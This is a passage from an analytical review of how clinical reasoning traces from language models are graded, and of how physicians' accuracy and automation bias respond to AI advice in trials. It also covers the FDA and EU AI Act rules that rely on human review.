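| Bleeding in the gut is the usual cause at his age | Guideline | Correct |
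| Ibuprofen and bowel cancer can both cause bleeding | Textbook | Correct |
| He needs both examinations | Earlier steps, guideline | Follows |

Last, she looks for what is missing, which is harder than checking the steps that are written down. The trace leaves out advice to stop taking ibuprofen, which may be causing the man to bleed, and a blood test for coeliac disease.

The false claim about ferritin does this man no harm, since a value of 8 means iron deficiency either way. But suppose the doctor's next patient is a woman with rheumatoid arthritis and a ferritin of 60. Her inflammation may be pushing the number up and hiding a deficiency. A doctor who believed step 2 would conclude that her iron stores are, if anything, better than they look, and might never search for bleeding. (Whether the model itself would apply the rule it wrote is a separate matter, since the concepts a model cites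 often do not drive its answers.)

Six of the seven claims are right, or 86%, but that figure depends on how many claims the trace contains. If it also restated the man's age, sex, symptoms and medication, ten of eleven claims would be right, or 91%, though the reasoning would be no better. The figure also doesn't account for omissions, so a grader needs to measure completeness as well. If the required points are iron deficiency, gut bleeding as the likely cause, the two examinations, stopping the ibuprofen and the coeliac test, the trace covers three of five.

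*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (revised 1 October 2026) recommends keeping correctness and completeness separate for this reason. It also recommends weighting each point by clinical importance and capping the total when a safety-critical point is missing, so that several trivial successes can't make up for a missed danger. Nobody has yet validated these proposals as a package, but the case for weighting is good. Ismail and colleagues (2026), in a preprint that the review cites, had clinicians write five difficult scenarios with 184 weighted criteria. The models they compared met 80 to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria, but only 32.4 to 41.7% of those with the highest weight. More than half of these critical criteria were not met by any model.

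### Instruments for people and instruments for models

Medical teachers have long graded written reasoning. Baker and colleagues published the IDEA tool in 2015 for medical students' hospital admission notes. It covers the patient summary, the differential diagnosis, the explanation of the reasoning and the alternatives. Schaye and colleagues revised it in 2022 as R-IDEA, for notes by more senior trainees. Under R-IDEA, the trace above would probably earn credit for linking the ferritin to iron deficiency and lose some for its thin list of alternatives.

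R-IDEA measures how well someone writes down their reasoning, and good writing is weaker evidence of competence in a model than in a trainee. According to *A rubric landscape*, researchers have not yet established how reliable R-IDEA is for model output.

In a script concordance test, the test-taker reads a hypothesis and then a new finding, and rates how far the finding should raise or lower belief in the hypothesis, from −2 to +2. The score depends on how the ratings compare with those of a panel of experts. For the anaemic man, the hypothesis might be bowel cancer and the new finding a clear colonoscopy last year. McCoy and colleagues (2025) gave 750 such items to ten models. The models did considerably worse than on conventional exams, choosing −2 and +2 too often and rarely choosing 0. These results are useful evidence about how models revise beliefs, but the test is a separate task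 and can't be scored from a reasoning trace.

HealthBench is the best known of the instruments built for models. Physicians wrote weighted criteria for each of its health conversations, with negative weights for harmful content, but the criteria mostly grade the answer. MedR-Bench comes closer to grading a trace. It has 1,453 cases from published case reports, each with reference reasoning. Ren and colleagues describe its automated verifier, which splits a model's output into steps and checks them against outside sources. MedR-Bench's developers found that most individual steps were accurate but that models left out critical ones. MedThink-Bench has 500 questions with expert-written rationales, and a language model checks whether each expected point appears.

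These automated verifiers make predictable errors. "Heavy periods are a common cause of iron deficiency" would pass a check against the literature, but it is irrelevant to a 68-year-old man. A trace may also lose marks if its reasoning is sound but differs from the reference. Older measures were even cruder. DR.BENCH, a 2023 benchmark for diagnostic reasoning, relied partly on word overlap, which treats "the ferritin is low" and "the ferritin is not low" as nearly identical.

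The review sorts what all these instruments cover into six dimensions:

| Dimension | What instruments now score | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising the problem | The written summary and differential in a clinical note | Whether the scores mean the same for model output |
| Differential and management | Quality, safety and completeness of answers; match with reference reasoning | Whether that reasoning produced the answer; bedside cues |
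| Synthesis over time | Order of events and trends across a record | Whether a later entry replaces an earlier one |
| Counterfactual reasoning | Whether the diagnosis changes when one decisive detail does, in maternal and child health | Other specialties; long records |
| Calibrated uncertainty | Whether "possible" stays "possible"; size of belief shifts | Uncertainty that should change as records build up |
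| Faithfulness | Whether an exam answer depends on each reasoning step, according to a redaction test | Free-text answers; long records |

The gap in the third row matters in ordinary practice. If the man's ferritin had risen from 8 to 90 after three months of tablets, a trace that still relied on the 8 would include a real result and put the events in the right order, but it would be wrong about his current iron stores. On uncertainty, Du and colleagues (2026) found that models kept the original level of diagnostic certainty in fewer than half of the cases tested. In other cases, for example, they turned a possible finding into a definite one.

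One reviewer screened the sources for this map and kept no complete search log, so the map may omit some instruments. Its six dimensions are provisional and partly overlap. The map is still a fair guide to what a hospital could use today, which is a set of partial tools.

### Twenty-one models, stage by stage

Researchers can also grade the intermediate products of reasoning instead of the trace itself. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a reference work for doctors. The newest models were GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, which their developers have since replaced. Each case unfolded in stages, with questions on the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the management, as well as miscellaneous questions. The models answered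 in free text, and a medical student matched each answer to the manual's list of options. Each model ran each case three times, for a total of 16,254 responses.

Overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Models did best on final diagnoses and worst on differentials, where the failure rate (the share of questions a model did not answer fully correctly) often exceeded 0.80. The researchers concluded that models settle too early on a single answer, while a clinician would keep several possibilities open.

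Much of that failure rate comes from the marking rule, under which an answer passed only if it named every correct option and no incorrect one. Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models*, a commentary on the study, puts accuracy on differentials at about 75% before the strict rule is applied. If a model judges each option correctly 75% of the time and the judgements are independent, it gets all the options right on a six-option question 0.75⁶ = 18% of the time and fails 82% of the time. With only one option to judge, the same model would fail 25% of the time. The rule is therefore likely to lower scores more on differentials, which have several right answers, than on final diagnoses, which usually have one.

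The models were worse at differentials than at final diagnoses under both rules, but the strict rule roughly doubles the gap. In the regression by Rao and colleagues, accuracy was 0.13 above the reference category for final diagnoses and 0.08 below it for differentials, a gap of 21 percentage points. Under the strict rule, failure rates were above 80% for differentials and, according to Peter Attia MD, below 40% for final diagnoses, a gap of more than 40 points.

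It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. Suppose the answer key for the anaemic man lists five causes: bowel cancer, stomach cancer, an ulcer, coeliac disease and fragile blood vessels in the gut. The last column below uses F1, which falls when an answer leaves out correct items or adds incorrect ones.

| Answer | Share of the key named | All-or-nothing mark | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer only | 20% | 0 | 0.33 |
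| Four of the five causes, nothing else | 80% | 0 | 0.89 |
| All five causes and ten others | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

All-or-nothing marking gives all three models zero, although only the one that named bowel cancer alone closed the case too early. A failure rate of 80% could therefore result from premature closure, near misses, or lists that are too long. To support their explanation, the researchers would need to count omissions and additions separately.

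A critic of another study has complained of the opposite bias. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) reported in *Science* that o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 89% on a set of management cases on which physicians had scored 34%. In a letter to the journal, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd points out that most of the marking scheme adds a point for each listed item and subtracts nothing for unnecessary or wrong ones. One question offers 19 points over 22 items, and a CT scan of the abdomen earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food. In another of Brodeur's experiments, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, and still got one mark out of two. Under such a rule, the answer with fifteen causes would beat the answer with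 four. Anyone comparing Brodeur's result with Rao's should check how each was marked before drawing conclusions about the models.

Several features of Rao's design also limit what can be concluded from the gap. The models received the next batch of findings even after failing the differential, according to Mass General Brigham's press release for the study, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. They could therefore reach a good final diagnosis without a good differential, because the case writers had already chosen the right tests. The researchers left optional reasoning settings switched off, so the results may understate what the same models could do. The cases are public, so the models may also have seen them in training, which would have raised their scores. No clinicians took the same test, so nobody knows how many doctors would name every option on the manual's list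 and nothing else.

According to the press release, every model reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with strict failure rates of up to 40% unless the release counts partly correct answers.

Rao and colleagues also propose a new summary score, PrIME-LLM. They plot accuracy in the five categories on the five axes of a radar chart and divide the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. If r₁ to r₅ are the accuracies in order around the chart, this works out as

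PrIME-LLM = (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5

The researchers prefer it to plain accuracy because it spreads the models further apart, with scores from 0.64 to 0.78, and is intended to favour balanced performance. But a model with the same accuracy r in every category scores r², and squaring accuracies of 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81. Most of the extra spread therefore comes from the squaring, and the two measures rank the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.98).

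The score also does not reliably penalise imbalance. A model at 0.8 in all five categories gets 0.64. A model at 0.5 on differentials and tests and 1.0 on the other three has the same average but gets 0.65, because its two weak categories are adjacent in the paper's ordering. The study found the most consistent weakness in those two categories.

The published responses concern the models' intended use and do not address the marking. *Chatboții AI pun diagnostice greșite în peste 80% dintre cazurile medicale. Studiu* (Ion, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google told the *Financial Times* their models direct people with medical questions to professionals, and that OpenAI's usage policy rules out medical advice that requires a licence unless a suitable professional is involved.

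### Counting right answers with wrong reasoning

To find out how often a right answer comes with unsound reasoning, experts would have to grade both the answer and the reasoning on the same cases, then count all four combinations of right or wrong answers with sound or unsound reasoning. *A rubric landscape* quotes results from more than a dozen clinical studies, but none of the quoted figures gives all four counts. The correctness paradox doesn't provide them either, because it concerns whether cited concepts drove the answer.

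Rao's figures allow a rough estimate of how often a model gets the final diagnosis right despite failing the differential. Suppose each case has one differential question and one final-diagnosis question. If a model fails more than 80% of differentials but fewer than 40% of final diagnoses, then at least 40% of cases must combine a failed differential with a correct final diagnosis (80 + 60 − 100). At most 20% of cases can combine a fully correct differential with a wrong final diagnosis.

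The 40% estimate shows that the final diagnosis is a poor guide to the quality of the differential before it. Quoting the figure as the rate of unsound reasoning would be a mistake, because a differential that lacks one cause out of five counts as failed here, and an experienced doctor would often be content with it.

A study by Ruan and colleagues (2025), cited in the review, suggests that a checklist isn't enough unless someone also checks whether the trace is right about each item. They graded long expert-level answers in nine fields, including medicine. On average, models addressed more than two-thirds of the items on the experts' checklists, but the best model scored only 33.4 out of 100 on F1, and coverage was only weakly related to accuracy. In the anaemia case, a trace could mention ferritin, ibuprofen, cancer and coeliac disease and be wrong about each.

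### How far human graders agree

Two clinicians may give the same trace different marks even when they use the same rubric. Researchers often report how closely graders agree as an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the traces rather than from the graders. A value of 1 means the graders agree perfectly.

For the original IDEA tool, the values were 0.53 for reporting, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making. Its developers supported using it for feedback to students but not for high-stakes decisions. R-IDEA had a higher value of 0.84 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.90). Both tools were tested on notes written by trainees. Traces from a single model may vary less than trainees' notes do, which would lower the value even if the same graders scored them.

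These numbers affect how often a single grader would wrongly pass or fail a trace. The typical error in one grader's mark is SD × √(1 − ICC), where SD is the standard deviation of the marks and ICC is the intraclass correlation. This error is 0.69 standard deviations at an ICC of 0.53 and 0.40 at an ICC of 0.84. If errors are normally distributed, a single grader would fail a trace whose true quality is half a standard deviation above the pass mark about 23% of the time at an ICC of 0.53 and about 11% of the time at 0.84. A trace half a standard deviation below the pass mark would wrongly pass at the same rates.

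If 0.53 is the reliability of one grader's scores, averaging the scores of five graders would raise it to 0.84. A hospital that can't afford five clinicians per trace could send only the borderline traces to a second grader, and could check for dangerous omissions separately, with a yes-or-no judgment that the total score can't override.

Rao and colleagues had one student grade each response, so they could not directly measure agreement between graders. But different students usually graded the three runs, and average scores varied little between runs. Matching an answer to a fixed list also leaves less room for opinion than judging an explanation.

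### Language models as judges

Because clinicians' time is expensive, many benchmarks use a second language model as the judge. The judge receives the output, usually with a rubric or a reference answer, and grades it on each criterion.

While preparing MR-Bench, their benchmark built from hospital records, Ren and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge affects scores. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answer 500 HealthBench items, and had two judges score the same answers. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's official judge, gave an average score of 0.247, while GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model from the same company, gave 0.420. The standard deviations were 0.016 and 0.015, so the difference is far too large to be noise.

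With a pass mark of 0.40, the model would fail under one judge and pass under the other for the same answers. The experiment doesn't show which judge was closer to what physicians would say. Because it tested only one model, it also can't show whether changing the judge would change the order of models on a leaderboard. The judges graded whole answers, and they may do better or worse on individual steps of a trace, where an error can be as small as "lowers" instead of "raises".

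Developers often defend a judge by citing its agreement with human graders, but the result depends heavily on how they measure agreement. Suppose a clinician and a judge each call 80% of steps sound. They would agree on 68% of steps by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84%, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. A judge that called every step sound would find no errors and have a kappa of zero, but it would still agree with the clinician on 80% of steps.

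In an audit described in the rubric review, Norman and colleagues (2026) compared 21 judge models over about half a million judgements and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points. Some judges gave the same verdict each time they repeated a judgement but were still heavily influenced by the order of the options. Correlation can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. MedThink-Bench reports that its judge's marks correlate strongly with those of experts, but a judge that marked every trace 20 points higher than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them and pass far too many traces.

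Breaking the task into yes-or-no questions seems to help. A question such as "Does the trace tell the patient to stop ibuprofen?" leaves a judge less room for interpretation than "Rate the safety of this plan from 1 to 5." In a study by Lee and colleagues (2025), also cited in the review, replacing rating scales with yes-or-no questions raised average agreement among twelve judge models by 0.45, though this figure is raw agreement and should be discounted for the same reason.

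Before relying on a judge, a hospital could have clinicians grade a sample of traces and plant errors in some of them, such as the false claim about ferritin. The share of planted errors that the judge catches and the share of sound steps that it wrongly flags would measure its usefulness better than an overall agreement figure. The hospital would need to repeat the check whenever the judge model changes, since even two models from the same family gave marks as different as 0.247 and 0.420.

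## How clinicians respond to fluent reasoning, right and wrong

A hospital can estimate how often a tool's reasoning steps are wrong by grading its traces, but this doesn't show how often doctors will notice. Researchers study whether clinicians notice errors by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

Automation bias, or over-relying on automated advice, can lead to what FDA calls errors of commission, where a clinician follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where she fails to act because nothing prompted her to. A doctor commits the first kind of error if she follows the anaemia tool's advice to stop the ibuprofen and wait three months, and the second if she forgets the coeliac test because it isn't in the trace.

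Measuring appropriate reliance requires both the share of right advice that clinicians follow and the share of wrong advice they follow. A doctor who follows 90% of both trusts the tool a great deal, but her own judgement rarely protects the patient when the tool is wrong.

### Why a trace might persuade, and why it might warn

Suppose the family doctor reads the dangerous version of the trace, which blames the anaemic man's bleeding on ibuprofen. The first three steps are true, so she finds nothing wrong when she checks them against the record, and she expects step 4 to be right as well. By then every abnormal result has an explanation, so nothing prompts her to look for another cause. Five steps also take longer to check than one sentence, and on a busy morning she may take them as a sign that the checking is already done. All this could happen whether the advice was right or wrong, so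 the trace would raise her trust in both.

The same trace could also help her avoid the mistake, because it shows the error in step 4. If she saw only the instruction to come back in three months, she might assume there was a good reason for it.

A trace can warn a reader about wrong advice only if it contains a wrong step that the reader can recognise. Often it may not, because a model can write plausible steps that lead to a wrong diagnosis. A model can also give correct advice but include a false step in the trace, such as the claim that inflammation lowers ferritin, and a careful reader might then reject the advice.

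The two accounts lead to opposite predictions about wrong advice. If traces mainly persuade clinicians, seeing the reasoning will make them follow wrong advice more often. If traces mainly alert them to errors, they will follow wrong advice less often while still following right advice.

People over-rely on automated advice even when it comes without a written argument. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of clinicians using AI. It describes a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were incorrect. Clinicians can also fail to benefit from a good model. In a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, also described in the review, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Neither study compared advice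 with and without a reasoning trace.

### Radiologists with and without a trace

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In late 2025 they recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist typed free-text diagnoses for 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* picture quiz. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images.

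The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without support or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which OpenAI had long since replaced. They left GPT-4's mistakes in the outputs. The "standard" output gave one diagnosis with a brief rationale or none (63 words on average). The differential list gave five diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification (209 words). The chain-of-thought output reasoned step by step to one diagnosis (189 words).

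| Output shown | Radiologists | First diagnosis right, of 20 | Gain over no support, in points (95% interval) | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 24 | 15 | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential list | 30 | 13 | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 16 | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges arise because the researchers reported cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately. In the chain-of-thought arm, every wrong diagnosis had an incorrect explanation.)

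Radiologists who saw a trace did best, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the unsupported group and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw the standard answer (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

The comparison with the differential list fits that conclusion, but the comparison with the standard answer does not. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses whether or not they saw the reasoning, so the trace made them neither more likely to accept errors nor better at catching them.

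The underlying counts confirm this. They can be worked out from the percentages and the size of each group:

| | Standard answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses followed | 320 of 360 | 340 of 368 |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 34 of 120 | 28 of 92 |
| Right answers that matched the model, as a share of all answers | 66.7% | 73.9% |

The difference in the last row is 7.2 points, which is the trace's entire advantage over the standard answer. Radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis and found the right one therefore added about the same amount to both groups' scores. Roughly 4.5 of the 7.2 points come from GPT-4 getting one more case right when it reasoned step by step. The other 2.7 come from radiologists who saw the trace following right diagnoses slightly more often (92% against 89%).

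The radiologists also showed little sensitivity to errors in the reasoning. In the chain-of-thought group, they followed 90.8% of right diagnoses that had a correct explanation and 94.0% of those that had an incorrect one. With 23 radiologists and 16 right diagnoses, these percentages are possible only if eight diagnoses fell in each category, so half of the model's right diagnoses came with a faulty explanation. Perhaps the radiologists recognised the diagnosis from the images and paid little attention to the text, or perhaps they read the text and missed the faults, but the experiment can't show which.

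The result for the differential list is more worrying. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options narrows what a doctor considers, and cite older research by Fischhoff and colleagues in which people had trouble noticing what a branching diagram left out. The list's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases. The right diagnosis was second in three of them and missing from the list in the other four. A longer list can therefore encourage the premature closure it is supposed to prevent. But the trace was wrong in only four cases, so some of the difference may come from the cases rather than the format.

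The study's main weakness is its small number of wrong diagnoses. The 30% figure for the trace comes from 92 answers about only four cases, so one unusually obvious error could change it a great deal. To compare the formats fairly, the researchers also looked only at cases where every format was right, or every format was wrong, in both diagnosis and explanation, and found no significant advantage for the trace. This analysis leaves out the cases on which the formats differed most, so it could miss a real effect. In a separate regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the trace as with the standard answer.

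When another analysis adjusted for the time radiologists took and the length of the texts, the trace's gain over no support fell from 12.2 to 4.6 points. The lower figure is hard to interpret because a trace is longer by design and takes time to read, so the adjustment may remove part of the trace's own effect.

The radiologists rated all the formats about equally helpful, so a hospital that chose a format based on its doctors' preferences could easily miss a difference in accuracy of the size reported here.

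### Physicians given planted errors

Spitzer's radiologists saw only the mistakes that GPT-4 happened to make. Researchers can study more wrong advice by writing the errors themselves. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned such a trial with GPT-4o in *Trust or Verify?* and reported its results in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

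The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

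Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received flawed advice. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors degraded performance by inducing automation bias, even in trained physicians. Some of the physicians probably did follow bad advice, but anyone who benefits from correct advice will also do worse when half of it is replaced with wrong advice, even if they ignore every error. The trial had no unaided group, so it can't show how much of the gap came from being misled and how much from losing good advice.

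If the second group got 90.5% of first-choice diagnoses right on the three cases with unaltered advice, it must have got about 62% right on the other three to average 76.1%. If unaided physicians would also have got 62% right on those other three cases, the errors did no harm, but if they would have got 85% right, the errors lowered accuracy by 23 points. Under the same assumption about the unaltered cases, at most 38% of the answers on the other three can have repeated a planted error, which is not far from the 30% that Spitzer and colleagues found.

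Bad advice still affected the physicians in the trial after 20 hours of training. Because all of them had the training, the trial doesn't show whether it helped.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), another preprint, Qazi and colleagues tested a warning cue. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. This time both groups received the errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

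Physicians who saw the cue scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the cue's two parts, a general accuracy figure and a traffic light, together, so it isn't clear which made the difference. The overall score also doesn't show whether a warning ever made someone reject good advice.

The traffic light may also work better on planted errors than on real ones. Other models are unlikely to make the same error that a researcher wrote into ChatGPT's answer, which makes it easier for them to flag. But when a model makes its own mistake on a difficult case, models trained on similar material may make the same mistake and give it a green light. A test with real errors would show how often this happens.

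Neither trial varied how much reasoning the physicians saw, so both provide evidence about fluent advice in general and only indirect evidence about traces. Still, a second opinion on the answer has an advantage over a longer explanation because it adds information from outside the model that made the mistake.

### Why the results differ

Three studies of how language models affect doctors seem to disagree, largely because they made different comparisons. One found that the models help, another found no effect and a third found harm.

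| Study | Model | Source of wrong advice | Comparison | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | The model's own errors | GPT-4 access against none | +2 points, not significant |
| Spitzer and colleagues | GPT-4 | The model's own errors, in 4 of 20 cases with a trace | Trace against no support | +12.2 points |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | GPT-4o | Planted in 3 of 6 cases | Flawed advice against unaltered advice | −14.0 points |
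| *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* | ChatGPT-5.1 | Planted in 3 of 6 cases | Warning cue against no cue | +7.6 points |

Only the first two rows compare clinicians who had a model's help with clinicians who didn't. The same tool could produce all four results. Doctors might do better with it than without it, worse when half its advice is wrong, and a little better again with a warning.

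The harm from wrong advice also depends on whether the model made the error itself or a researcher planted it. Models tend to make their own mistakes on difficult cases, where an unaided doctor might also have failed, so following the bad advice does less harm than it seems to. A researcher can plant an error in an easy case, where bad advice can mislead a doctor who would otherwise have been right. Planted errors are useful for studying how doctors respond to wrong advice, but the size of the resulting harm depends on which cases the researcher chose.

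How the advice reaches the doctor also matters. Spitzer and colleagues showed it with every case, while Qazi and colleagues let physicians decide whether to look. Timing may also have an effect. Sánchez proposes that doctors form their own hypotheses before consulting a system, which should make them less likely to anchor on bad advice. But Spitzer and colleagues cite a 2015 trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues in which diagnostic suggestions improved general practitioners' accuracy when they came early, and barely helped once the doctors had formed a hypothesis. Forming a hypothesis first may therefore lead doctors to resist good advice as well as bad.

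### How accurate the doctor and the tool are together

A formula shows how these factors combine. Let p be the share of cases in which the tool's advice is right, a the share of right advice that the clinician follows, and b the share of wrong advice that she follows. Let h₁ be the probability that she decides correctly when she overrides right advice, and h₂ the probability that she decides correctly when she overrides wrong advice.

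If the advice is right, she can succeed by following it (a) or by overriding it and finding another acceptable decision ((1 − a)h₁). If the advice is wrong, following it always fails, so she can succeed only by overriding it and then deciding correctly ((1 − b)h₂). Weighting the two situations by how often they occur gives

Team accuracy = p[a + (1 − a)h₁] + (1 − p)(1 − b)h₂

Take a = 0.9, b = 0.3, h₁ = 0.6 and h₂ = 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, although a and b are close to what Spitzer and colleagues found for the trace. With a tool that is right 80% of the time,

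0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.838, or 83.8%

With a tool that is right half the time,

0.5 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.655, or 65.5%

If a clinician who gets 70% of cases right on her own relied on both tools in the same way, her accuracy would rise by 13.8 points with the first and fall by 4.5 with the second. She would break even with a tool that is right about 57% of the time. The comparison assumes the cases are equally hard for her in both situations. That is reasonable if the tool does worse because the patients differ from those in its tests, but not if the cases have become harder for everyone.

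The value of h₁ depends on the task. Several treatment plans may be acceptable for one patient, so a doctor can reject a good plan and choose another good one. If only one diagnosis counts as correct, rejecting it is always a mistake, so h₁ is zero and team accuracy in the two examples falls to 79.0% and 62.5%. The value used for h₂ may be too high. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone beat every group of radiologists, so the group with traces must have scored below 80%. Given how often the radiologists in that group followed the model, they must have found the right diagnosis less than 44% of the time after rejecting a wrong one.

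Suppose a more persuasive trace raises the share of right advice that a doctor follows from 90% to 98%, and the share of wrong advice from 30% to 60%. The doctor then follows nearly all the right advice, but also twice as much of the wrong advice.

| Clinician (illustrative) | a | b | Tool right 80% of the time | Tool right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works unaided | – | – | 70.0% | 70.0% |
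| Follows selectively | 0.90 | 0.30 | 83.8% | 65.5% |
| Follows a persuasive trace | 0.98 | 0.60 | 83.4% | 59.6% |
| Follows everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 80.0% | 50.0% |

The persuasive trace lowers the team's accuracy by about six points with the worse tool but only 0.4 points with the better one, a drop too small for a trial the size of Spitzer's to detect. A trial that uses an accurate model and reports only the team's accuracy could therefore make a trace look acceptable even though it doubles the rate at which doctors follow wrong advice. To catch this, researchers have to report a and b separately and include enough wrong advice to estimate b well.

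In the formula, raising a by one point adds p(1 − h₁) points to team accuracy, and raising b by one point subtracts (1 − p)h₂ points. With these numbers, a one-point increase in how often clinicians follow right advice offsets a 3.2-point increase in how often they follow wrong advice when the tool is right 80% of the time, but only a 0.8-point increase when it is right half the time.

By the same formula, when the tool is right more than about 90% of the time, the selective clinician in this example does worse than one who follows all its advice, because she loses more by rejecting correct advice than she gains by catching errors. Something similar may have happened in Goh's trial, where the physicians scored far below GPT-4 alone. A high test score is still not enough reason for doctors to defer to a tool, because the score may not hold for their own patients. The formula also counts every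 error equally, but for the anaemic man, an unnecessary endoscopy is a much smaller mistake than a missed cancer. A doctor may therefore be right to override advice more readily in one direction than in the other.

### Rules that rely on human review

Under both US and European rules, a person is expected to catch the tool's mistakes. In the United States, this expectation affects which software FDA regulates as a medical device, because one criterion for falling outside the device definition is that a professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation.

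In its current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, FDA acknowledges that this kind of review has limits. In the agency's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. FDA also says that automation bias increases when urgent action is required. It recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected data. It warns against information overload and advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first, which is a reason not to show pages of raw reasoning.

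Software that analyses medical images fails a different criterion and remains a device regardless of the quality of its explanations. A commercial version of the tool in Spitzer's experiment would therefore need to meet device requirements.

The 2026 guidance is less strict than the 2022 version about software that gives a single recommendation. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists this among the main changes. FDA says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Spitzer's results give some support to this change, since radiologists resisted a wrong single diagnosis much better than a wrong diagnosis at the top of a list.

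The legal criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable, while the experiments measure what clinicians do. The radiologists in Spitzer's study had step-by-step reasoning, relevant expertise and no time limit, and they still followed 30% of the wrong diagnoses. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion. A useful test would include wrong recommendations and measure how often clinicians follow them, instead of asking whether they find the explanation clear.

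Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand their capacities and limitations (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

Most clinical decision-support software that counts as a medical device will fall under these rules. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that an AI medical device is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, and that the law requires this for the vast majority of such products.

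These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives the original deadline for medical devices as 2 August 2027. A system already on the market by the new date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

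The rules for medical devices could change again before then. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate revision of EU device law that would exempt AI medical devices from most of the AI Act's requirements, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*.

The July regulation also softened the Act's duty on staff training. Organisations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate, and now have to take measures to help staff develop that literacy. The Qazi trials suggest that awareness and training may not be enough under either version of the duty. Physicians in the first trial had spent 20 hours learning to evaluate a model's output critically, but still did worse when the advice contained errors. In the second trial, equally aware physicians did better when the screen also showed which recommendations to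 doubt.

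## Testing on altered and unfamiliar cases

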